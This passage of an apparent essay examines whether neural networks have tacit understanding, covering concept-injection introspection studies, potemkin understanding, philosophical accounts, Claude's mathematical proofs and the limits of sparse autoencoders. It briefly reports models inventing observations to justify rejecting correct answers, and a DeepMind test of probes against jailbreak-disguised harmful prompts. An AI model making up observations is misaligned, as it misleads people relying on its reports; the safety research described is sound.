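3. Meanwhile, change the activations *h* at one layer to *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection.

When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already mentioned it could have noticed the oddity by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one.

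The injection might simply have made the model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey therefore injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't answer "yes" any more often.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. This influence must not run through words the model has already produced. The model must also represent the state as its own, rather than just express its content. Claude's account of how it adds fails the first condition. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may fail the second, if it learned this in training. The injections are good evidence for the two causal conditions, but Lindsey acknowledges that they don't directly demonstrate the fourth.

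Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in several dozen trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 13 per cent. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whichever concept the researchers had injected.

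This suggests that the models could detect that something was unusual but had little access to what it was. Even some of the correct names may not be evidence of detection, because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread anyway. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

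Some of the reports were also less specific than they looked. At one setting where the effect was strong, Qwen answered in 29 per cent of injection trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the main effect is real.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects concepts injected into it. Some features in the model's later layers promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates earlier features that suppress the "No" features, and the model then reports an injected thought. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. Before its chat training, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not one had occurred, so it learned to tell the difference only later.

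Chat training also seems to hide some of this ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent.

### What are the models detecting?

Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's main experiment "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. The models still couldn't tell the new trials from injections when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt.

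Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting oddities in general. They couldn't test Claude Opus 4.1 because only Anthropic can alter its activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated concept injected while they read it. So they can keep an injected concept separate from the text they read, though this doesn't show they can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

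A model may also detect more than its answers show. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined the probabilities that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to possible answers and found weaker signs of detection there too. The paper does not establish whether those signs would distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt.

Even a model that passed the harder test might not represent its own states. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and caused by the alteration they describe, but the program would only be carrying out a rule. Cummins raised the same problem about chess programs. To settle it, researchers need to know how a model produces its reports as well as how often they are right.

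### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Models can also make a correct statement about a subject and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names such failures after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Asking for a definition is a reasonable way to test people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues express this mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every definition or example it treats as valid and 0 to the rest, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which:

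if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*, for every *f* that a human might have

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in *S* right but its interpretation *f* differs from the correct one, *f*\*. This is possible because getting everything in *S* right guarantees a correct interpretation only for humans. An exam that works for people may therefore not work for a model, which can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would.

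In one study, seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of their definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when deciding whether something was an example, and 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them.

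The published figure for the first of these tasks is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, undoes the same doubling in the study's automated tests. This halves the reported rates, but the remaining errors are still too common to dismiss.

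In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but didn't follow it when completing a poem. It chose a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

It is less clear that no person would make such mistakes, because Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples and did not give people the same test. Some of the psychology questions asked whether posts from an internet forum showed a particular bias, and people who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a stranger has committed it. The rhyming mistake is much harder to explain as a disagreement of this kind.

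OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, took only the two automated tests. GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning, took them too. In the first, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 per cent. In the second, models graded answers to questions they had written, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with errors in 33 per cent of cases against 23.

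These models are all old now, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with current ones, so its error rates may no longer apply. Some newer models still show a related failure, in which they state the right answer to the specific problem they are solving but don't act on it. *TuringSpace* (2026) used interactive visual puzzles to test open-weight models that reason at length. In one puzzle, a model correctly concluded where a falling block would land, but then submitted its first guess because it was unsure how far the block would fall. In 36 attempts, models worked out the correct solution but rejected it, and in 86 per cent of these they made up an observation.

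People who can state a rule have often learned to use it too. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, children can eventually state what they know because their minds have re-encoded a skill they already had. But a language model can learn the definition of a rhyme scheme from textbooks and independently learn from poems how to write verse. So a correct definition doesn't prove that the model can use the concept, just as Claude's incorrect claim that it adds by carrying doesn't prove that it can't add.

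Teaching a model to describe how it does something doesn't replace the ability to do it. Suppose engineers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer that it adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. The explanation would be true, but learning it might not make the model any better at adding. If later training changed how the model adds, it might keep giving the same explanation.

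## Does the comparison with tacit skill show that networks understand?

People who compare neural networks with skilled humans usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. People understand many things that they can't make explicit.
2. So a system can understand something without making it explicit.
3. Much of what a neural network has learned isn't explicit either.
4. So that fact alone doesn't show that the network lacks understanding.

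If premise 1 is true, the argument removes an objection to the claim that networks understand, but it gives no reason to think that any network does. Similarly, someone can drive well without a licence, but lacking one is hardly evidence that a person can drive.

The argument also works only if "explicit" means the same thing throughout. The human cases mostly concern what people can report, whereas critics of neural networks usually complain that nobody can find the rules inside them. People who can't state a rule may still have it tokened in their brains, unless the Dreyfuses are right that experts stop using rules. Human skill is therefore a good precedent for a system that can't state what it knows, but it is doubtful whether the precedent extends to a system in which the rules aren't tokened.

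Premise 1 also depends on the assumption that skill of this kind amounts to understanding. A cyclist can balance, but it is less obvious that she understands balance.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Good performance alone doesn't show that a network understands. Ned Block imagined a machine that takes all its replies from a table of conversations its programmers wrote in advance. Nobody could build it, because even if a judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns could go 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in a human body. But in principle the machine could converse as well as a person, even though its programmers would have done all the thinking behind its replies.

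If someone scrambled the table so that the machine could still find its replies but nobody could read them, the machine would resemble the skilled person in the way the argument requires. It would do well, and no investigator could find the rules it goes by. It would still lack understanding because of how it produces its replies, not because it is opaque, so a positive test for understanding has to take that process into account.

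Millière and Buckner make a related distinction between performance and competence. A high score is only provisional evidence of competence, because the test may resemble the training data or reward a shallow trick. They describe an experiment that guards against both, in which researchers trained models only on text where every verb stood next to its subject. The models still matched verbs to subjects that were many words away. Memorizing training sentences would not have helped, since none had that form. Matching the verb to the nearest noun always worked in training, but here it would have produced errors such as "The keys to the cabinet is". The models had evidently learned something more general about grammar, the standard example of tacit knowledge in humans.

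### Does understanding require explanation?

A positive test for understanding is harder to specify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding *that* something is so (for example, that a meeting is at two o'clock) from understanding *why* it is so (for example, why a house burnt down). In a well-known example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a young child learns from a parent that faulty wiring caused the house fire. The child can report the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and so doesn't understand why the house burnt down.

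The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), describes what the child lacks as a set of abilities. People who understand why the house burnt down can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of the fire
- explain it in their own words
- infer from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely
- draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as an overloaded socket in an office
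- give the right explanation when they hear about the fire
- give the right explanation of a similar fire

Several of these abilities require putting reasons into words. Hills would therefore say that a cyclist who can't say anything about how she stays upright has a skill but doesn't understand why she stays upright.

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton disagreed in "Understanding without Explanation" (2009). He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowing what caused something or why it had to happen, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways. For example, Mars sometimes seems from Earth to stop and move backwards for a few weeks. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see how this happens as the Earth overtakes Mars on an inner orbit, but still be unable to explain what they saw. Lipton thought such people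 had real understanding, and that their knowledge of the cause was tacit.

The disagreement is partly about which abilities should be called understanding. Suppose a mechanic can repair engines she has never seen before but can't say what she is responding to. She probably has some of the causal knowledge that Lipton had in mind. But she couldn't explain that knowledge to an apprentice or justify an expensive repair to a customer, and we often want both from someone who understands why an engine failed.

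The choice between Hills's and Lipton's accounts makes a large difference for neural networks. The modular addition network can output only numbers, so on Hills's account it can't understand why a sum has the answer it has. Lipton's account leaves open whether it can, but the benefits he describes are kinds of knowledge, so we would first have to decide whether the network knows anything. Hills's list of six abilities also has to be interpreted carefully, because Block's machine could recite a good explanation of the fire, and it would have all six if they only required producing the right words.

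### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn proposes a less demanding account that is meant to apply to machines as well as people. An athlete who consistently catches balls understands something about how they move, on this account, even without any physics. A system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an internal model of some aspect of the thing that is good enough for the purpose.
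- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links connect the model to the thing. In Othello-GPT, for example, each token stands for a particular square.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Block's machine fails the second condition. Freeborn explains the difference between memorising and learning a pattern in terms of compression. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits it takes to list the data, *L*(*H*) the number it takes to state a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the number it takes to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out. A hypothesis compresses the data only if:

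*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a complete table takes about 87,000 bits. A short program that adds two numbers and finds the remainder might take 1,000 bits and would give every answer in the table.

The formula is harder to apply to a network. Freeborn trained one for this task. Judging by its design, it has roughly 400,000 weights, which would take far more space to store than the table. Freeborn therefore looks for signs that the weights follow a compact pattern, such as scores that depend on only a few frequencies. The system's answers must also stay right when irrelevant things change, such as the background of a picture, because compression alone doesn't rule out a very short hypothesis like "anything with this watermark is a horse".

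In another of Freeborn's cases, a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learned about a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. For points in and around it, the network learned to predict the value of

*F* = (2 − √(*x*² + *y*²))² + *z*² − 0.7²

which is negative inside the dough, zero on its surface and positive everywhere else. At (2, 0, 0), in the middle of the dough, *F* is −0.49. At (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the hole, it is 4 − 0.49 = 3.51. The training data consisted entirely of points and their values, with no information about holes. Yet the surface where the trained network's output is zero is in one piece and has exactly one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property of the torus, although it has no concept of a hole.

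That seems generous, because a network that predicts *F* accurately enough everywhere can hardly avoid getting the hole right. A separate, conventional program traced the surface and counted the holes. Freeborn's fourth condition requires the system itself to work out the property, and he treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, nothing in the system works out that there is one hole. Two of Freeborn's other cases, modular addition and Othello, are more convincing because the networks themselves produce the sums and the legal moves.

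Explicit variables can still improve a system's understanding. Freeborn built two systems to predict where Mars appears in the sky, using the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. One fitted the planet's position directly as a curve over time. The other fitted the parameters of an ellipse around the sun and used fixed geometry to convert them into positions in the sky. Both captured real regularities, but only the second provided a value for the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. That value was 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093. However, much of the credit belongs to Kepler, because Freeborn built his elliptical orbit into the system by hand.

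Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that deep networks often understand their subjects, but seldom in the way scientists aim to. Ideally, scientists derive a phenomenon from something more basic, express the result in symbols that others can check and improve, and cover many phenomena with a few principles. Networks track real patterns, but tend to do so in many separate pieces and with variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject. Evidence that one piece is right then gives little support to the others. Freeborn thinks such patchworks are common partly because training rewards accurate answers, and a patchwork is often easier to find than a unified method. On his view, then, ideal understanding includes an explicit statement in symbols, but a system can understand something without one.

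Such modest conditions also admit odd cases, such as a pocket calculator, which seems to meet all four. Its circuits model addition, it doesn't look sums up in a table, its keys and display connect it to numbers, and it works out the answers. Freeborn could accept this, because he offers a deliberately thin notion of understanding as common ground for the debate. But then, when we say that a network understands addition, we claim no more for it than we would for a calculator.

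### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz have a better answer to the calculator. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, according to what the model connects:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different manifestations of one thing through a single feature. One such feature responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and even to lines of code that draw eyes.
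- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes in the world.
- **Principled understanding:** the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

Each tier builds on the one before. A calculator has a compact circuit for addition, but nothing in it connects the numeral 5 with the word "five" or with five apples, so it doesn't reach even the first tier. The modular addition network does little better. It replaced its memorised answers with a general method, the kind of change that leads to principled understanding, but each number was an arbitrary token that appeared in only one form. Language models are better candidates because the same things appear in their training data in many forms.

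On this account, understanding requires some explicit representation. A feature is explicit in the sense that the model can use it, and Beckmann and Queloz rely on interventions to show that the model does use it. But a model can have principled understanding without representing the principle itself, as long as a circuit implements it.

Of the four accounts, only Hills's requires a system to be able to state its reasons, and none requires investigators to be able to interpret the system. Claim 1, that understanding requires explicit representation, is therefore plausible if it is about usable features, or about understanding why in Hills's sense. It is much less plausible if it means that every rule a system relies on must be explicitly represented.

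### What skilled people have besides skill

Even if tacit understanding is possible, networks may lack something that makes human skill a form of understanding. Ryle stressed that skilled people notice their lapses and correct them. A cook who usually seasons by feel can taste a sauce, find it too salty and think about what went wrong. A network that produces its answer in one step cannot check that answer and correct it.

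Current models get the opportunity by writing and using tools. Anthropic describes how, in 2026, an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros that matter of a function describing the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

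They proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent, but they did not prove the hypothesis. Subagents then searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. The person mostly offered encouragement, which seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubts that it could make progress.

This is reflection and correction of a kind, but much of it took place in text and code that passed between many runs of the network. Whether it counts depends on what we take the system to be. Freeborn allows a whole group to have a model that none of its members has. A honeybee that has found nectar dances to show the nectar's direction and distance, and other bees combine the information from several dances to find it. The colony in effect does trigonometry that no single bee can do. If a colony can be the system that understands,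 so can Claude together with its subagents and their notes.

The cook still has an advantage, because what she learns this week may change how she seasons next week. Refereeing a proof doesn't alter a model's weights, so Claude's skill stays the same unless engineers train it again. It can later use what it learned from 650 failures only if someone gives it the notes.

Another difference is that human skill grows out of a body and a shared practice, whereas a language model may have learned about rainbows only from text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject the argument that such a model can't represent the world, and cite studies in which the relations between colours, or between directions, inside a model mirrored the real ones. The colour-naming test described earlier also suggests that such a model can represent the world.

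Even so, the model depends on people who have seen colours and written about them, and it may miss whatever nobody writes down. That is a serious limitation for cycling, where most of the skill is never put into words, but it matters much less for arithmetic or Othello.

A shared practice also determines what counts as a mistake. Chick sexers learned which birds they had got wrong because experts checked their work. Beckmann and Queloz discuss two views of how a model's features could be right or wrong. The first requires only that people can assess how the model applies them. The second requires that a feature have the function of representing something. Training might give it that function by keeping whatever reduces errors, much as natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood. If the function of Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is to represent the bridge, the feature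 was in error when researchers amplified it and Claude described itself as the bridge. Language models plausibly meet the standard on either view, so the lack of a human apprenticeship does not settle whether they understand.

People may also transfer what they learn more widely than networks do. Freeborn recounts how Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, trained a small network to output whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers close to those in its training data but failed on odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so a network could get every training example right, and every odd number wrong, by copying the other digits and always putting 0 at the end. A person would probably have guessed that the task was to copy the number. The larger networks in the taxi and orbit studies also did well on familiar tasks but failed when researchers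 changed the route or asked about forces.

But human skill can be narrow too. Freeborn points out that a physicist who is good at catching balls on Earth would probably miss them on the moon, where gravity is weaker. The physicist could use Newton's laws to calculate where the ball would land, but that would be explicit knowledge. If people can apply what they know so widely partly because they also have explicit knowledge, a network's narrowness doesn't show that its tacit skill is inferior to theirs. The same may be true of correction, since the cook improves her sauce by thinking about it. It would then matter whether networks also have something explicit to add to their skill.

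### A proof signed by Claude

Current language models write explanations and proofs, so they are poor examples of systems that can't put anything into words. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never takes a vector out of it. For example, the operator that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, *x*) leaves every point on the line *x* = *y* where it is, so that line is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant line.

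In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, let ℓ² be the space of infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator that moves every entry one place along and puts a 0 at the front has no invariant line, but it does have a larger invariant subspace, the sequences that begin with 0. The question was whether every bounded operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An operator is bounded if it can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

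Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

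Nine days before finding the proof, Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier problem. OpenAI's operator consists of blocks, and projections that commute with the operator keep the blocks apart. Commuting means that the order in which we apply the projection and the operator doesn't matter. The operator therefore never takes a vector out of the subspace that such a projection projects onto, so OpenAI's operator still has invariant subspaces. Claude instead joined copies of the same block through small perturbations.

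Claude followed someone else's reasoning, used a similar idea for a harder purpose, and explained why the result holds, which are the kinds of thing Hills asks for. It could not have looked the proof up in a table of existing writing, because nobody had proved the result before.

Still, one paper is limited evidence of an ability, and an examiner would ask further questions. A good question would be why the subspace has to be closed. Without that requirement, the problem would be easy. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form a subspace that the operator *T* maps into itself. No such list can produce every vector in ℓ², so there is always an invariant subspace if it needn't be closed.

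*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) tested this in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, Claude's proof no longer passed, and they could prove the opposite of the altered statement. Three separate checkers accepted the original proof, and the auditors confirmed that its formal statement matches the problem.

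The reasons Claude gives in the new paper are about operators, so anyone with the right training can check them without relying on Claude's descriptions of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it had carried the 1 was about its own processing, and researchers had to trace its features to find out that the claim was wrong. The model in the new paper can therefore report its mathematics even if it can't report how it processes it.

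The written and formal arguments differ slightly, however. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* notes that the Lean version obtains the operator as a limit in a weaker sense than the paper does, and one of its estimates has an extra factor of two. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a proof can pass Lean without matching the written argument behind it, and gives as an example a proof by OpenAI about the equations of fluid flow. Lean shows that Claude's theorem is true, but somebody has to read the paper, as Anthropic's researchers did, to judge whether it gives good reasons for the theorem. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has also published a step-by-step explanation of the construction, so people can evidently learn its ideas from the model.

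The proof in the paper shows why joining the blocks works, but not what in the model's activations led it to try this. For the earlier result on zeros, Anthropic published transcripts and Claude's own account of how it got there. The transcripts are useful evidence, because what the model wrote at one point influenced what it did later. But they don't show how the weights and activations produced each new step.

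Human mathematicians, too, can often give a complete proof without knowing where the idea came from. The comparison with tacit skill suits the part of Claude's work that involves choosing what to try next. Lean would accept the resulting proof whether that choice came from a unified grasp of the subject or from a patchwork of partial rules that suggests many bad ideas and a few good ones, with later checks to remove the bad ones.

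## Can people interpret a network whose knowledge is tacit?

Mathematicians can check Claude's proof without knowing how the model found it. But predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or finding out whether it is deceiving its users, requires knowing more about how it produces its answers. According to claim 2, people can learn this only if the network's representations are explicit, which here means readable. Interpretability researchers had some reason to hope for readable representations, because they kept finding features they could name.

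### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay he wrote while working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two views of how networks encode the features they use. The weak view is that networks encode some or many of these features as directions in activation space, while the strong view is that they encode all or nearly all of them this way. Finding many readable features is compatible with both views.

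Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often also assume that each direction has a single meaning, which people can understand without studying the rest of the network. If this and the strong view are both true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what the network computes. This is the strong feature hypothesis. It would be very convenient for safety research, because investigators could check the list for anything dangerous.

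Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak view. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of many examples. But such examples can't establish the strong view, because a method that looks for directions won't find anything else.

The assumption about meaning could fail even if the strong view were true. Suppose a network repeats some step five times and stores the count along one direction in its activations. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but nothing in the texts corresponds to this count, so they would have to understand the procedure before they could interpret the feature.

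A longer list of features can also explain less. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with room for more features might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both lists cover every case, but only the shorter one shows that the network represents colour and shape separately. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, the lists would have 40 and 400 features. At the extreme, an autoencoder could learn a separate feature for every example in its data, and we would learn nothing from them about what the examples have in common.

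### A regress of features

Smith's most general objection resembles Ryle's regress. Suppose we explain a network's legal chess moves by saying that it represents the board internally. The network still has to produce a move from that representation, which is much the same problem as producing one from the real board. At some point it must carry out a step without representing how to do it.

Features for concepts raise the same difficulty. If a network recognises Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, we still need to know what activates that feature. The feature might respond only to Arabic letters, or it might also depend on grammar, and we can't tell which from the label "Arabic".

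A defender of the strong feature hypothesis can reply that a feature is a variable, which nobody expects to understand anything. Fixed weights combine features, as they did in the modular addition network. This reply stops the regress, but it gives up the claim that a list of features is a complete description. We would also need to know what the weights do with the features, and that may be as hard to understand as the original network.

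Some behaviour may not depend on any feature that corresponds to the reason for it. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network's evaluation of a position is a number that anyone can read. But if AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a deep search found that it led to better positions, the preference depends on many evaluations. There may be no state that represents the reason, just as nothing in Dennett's chess program represented the aim of getting its queen out early.

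The example shows that a system can make excellent decisions for reasons that no list of its features would include. However, the search is ordinary code outside the network, so networks themselves may not work this way.

Smith later concluded that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress probably refutes the versions of the hypothesis that assume each feature has a single meaning. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format without saying what they mean, though he doubts that too. He says the strong hypothesis was once very influential among interpretability researchers but is much less so now.

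### Days arranged in a circle

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

If Monday is at the start of the circle, the day *d* days later has the coordinates cos(2π*d*/7) and sin(2π*d*/7). The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second is different for every day but doesn't keep the days in order, since it is 0.43 for Thursday, 0.78 for Tuesday and 0.97 for Wednesday. Both coordinates are needed to place the days in order around the circle.

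This is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single direction. Defenders can widen the definition of a feature to include circles and other shapes, but the hypothesis rules out less with each shape they add. Smith compares these additions to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to defend the theory that the planets orbit the Earth.

Researchers can also misread a circle after finding it. The study that discovered the weekday circle also found that phrases about early or late hours moved a day's activation slightly towards the day before or after, which suggested that the circle represented time continuously. If so, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might mean midnight. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three models and reported its main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

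The model processed sentences that combined a clock time with a day. Of the variation due to the time, 99.8 per cent lay outside the plane that contains the circle. Within the plane, the time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much.

Interventions confirmed that position on the circle doesn't encode the hour. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers moved the day's activation halfway towards the next day's, which had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. An equally large push out of the circle's plane, in the direction that separated late hours from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

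When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, little near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary web text, too, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in between. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and the continuous ring was a curve that researchers had drawn through them.

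This makes the days somewhat more like an ordinary list of features, with one entry for each day. But an accurate description must also include how the days are arranged, because the models use that order when they count forward from Monday.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

The strong feature hypothesis led researchers to expect sparse autoencoders to be useful in practice. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they helped recognise harmful requests. They made the task difficult by disguising some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

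The researchers compared two probes for recognising harmful prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. One was an ordinary linear probe, which can use any direction, and the other could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't occurred in training.

The linear probe did better on the new prompts than the autoencoder's features, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They thought a probe that can use any direction might learn accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts, whereas a few meaningful features should capture what harmful requests have in common. The probe scored over 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single feature could fit even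 the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another test measured what the autoencoder leaves out. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on prompts similar to the training data and by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt. The approximation had therefore lost information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases, which a safety probe has to handle.

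The result counts against sparse autoencoders, but less clearly against the strong view. The linear probe found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so this information is explicit in the usable sense. The model may represent harmful intent and the autoencoder failed to learn it, or the model may have no such concept and the probe's direction is a mixture of many others. Smith and colleagues consider both explanations possible and suspect that several things went wrong at once.

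Other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on a wide range of probing tasks and found no consistent advantage. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they compared the autoencoders with a strong enough method.

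Other results are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier and stop a model from producing a certain kind of computer code. They point out that each study examined a single example, and that some made more rigorous comparisons than others.

The best reason to keep using autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody was looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so investigators must already know what they want to find. In the DeepMind study, an autoencoder feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts surprisingly well. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the data. The correction also improved the linear probe, so the final comparison understates the autoencoder's contribution. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data flaws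 without using an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

### Are there explanations inside the network?

A network may contain explanations that people can extract, even if no list of features describes it completely. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. The world has regularities, and so does data about it. A network that handles new cases well must have learned some of these regularities, and its internal structure reflects them. A description of that structure would explain why the network generalises as it does.

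On this view, an explanation can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 isn't faithful in this sense, although carrying the 1 gives the right sum.

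They don't assume that features must be directions, so Smith's criticisms of the strong feature hypothesis don't undermine most of their argument. They also accept that investigators can't avoid making assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that few features are active at once and that features combine by addition. How much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a model is safe, for instance, requires more precision than roughly steering it.

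The weak point is the inference that if a network has structure, people can understand it. Suppose a network has 100 billion weights and researchers find a description a hundred times shorter. That would be a real discovery about the network's structure, but the description would still contain a billion numbers, too many for anyone to read.

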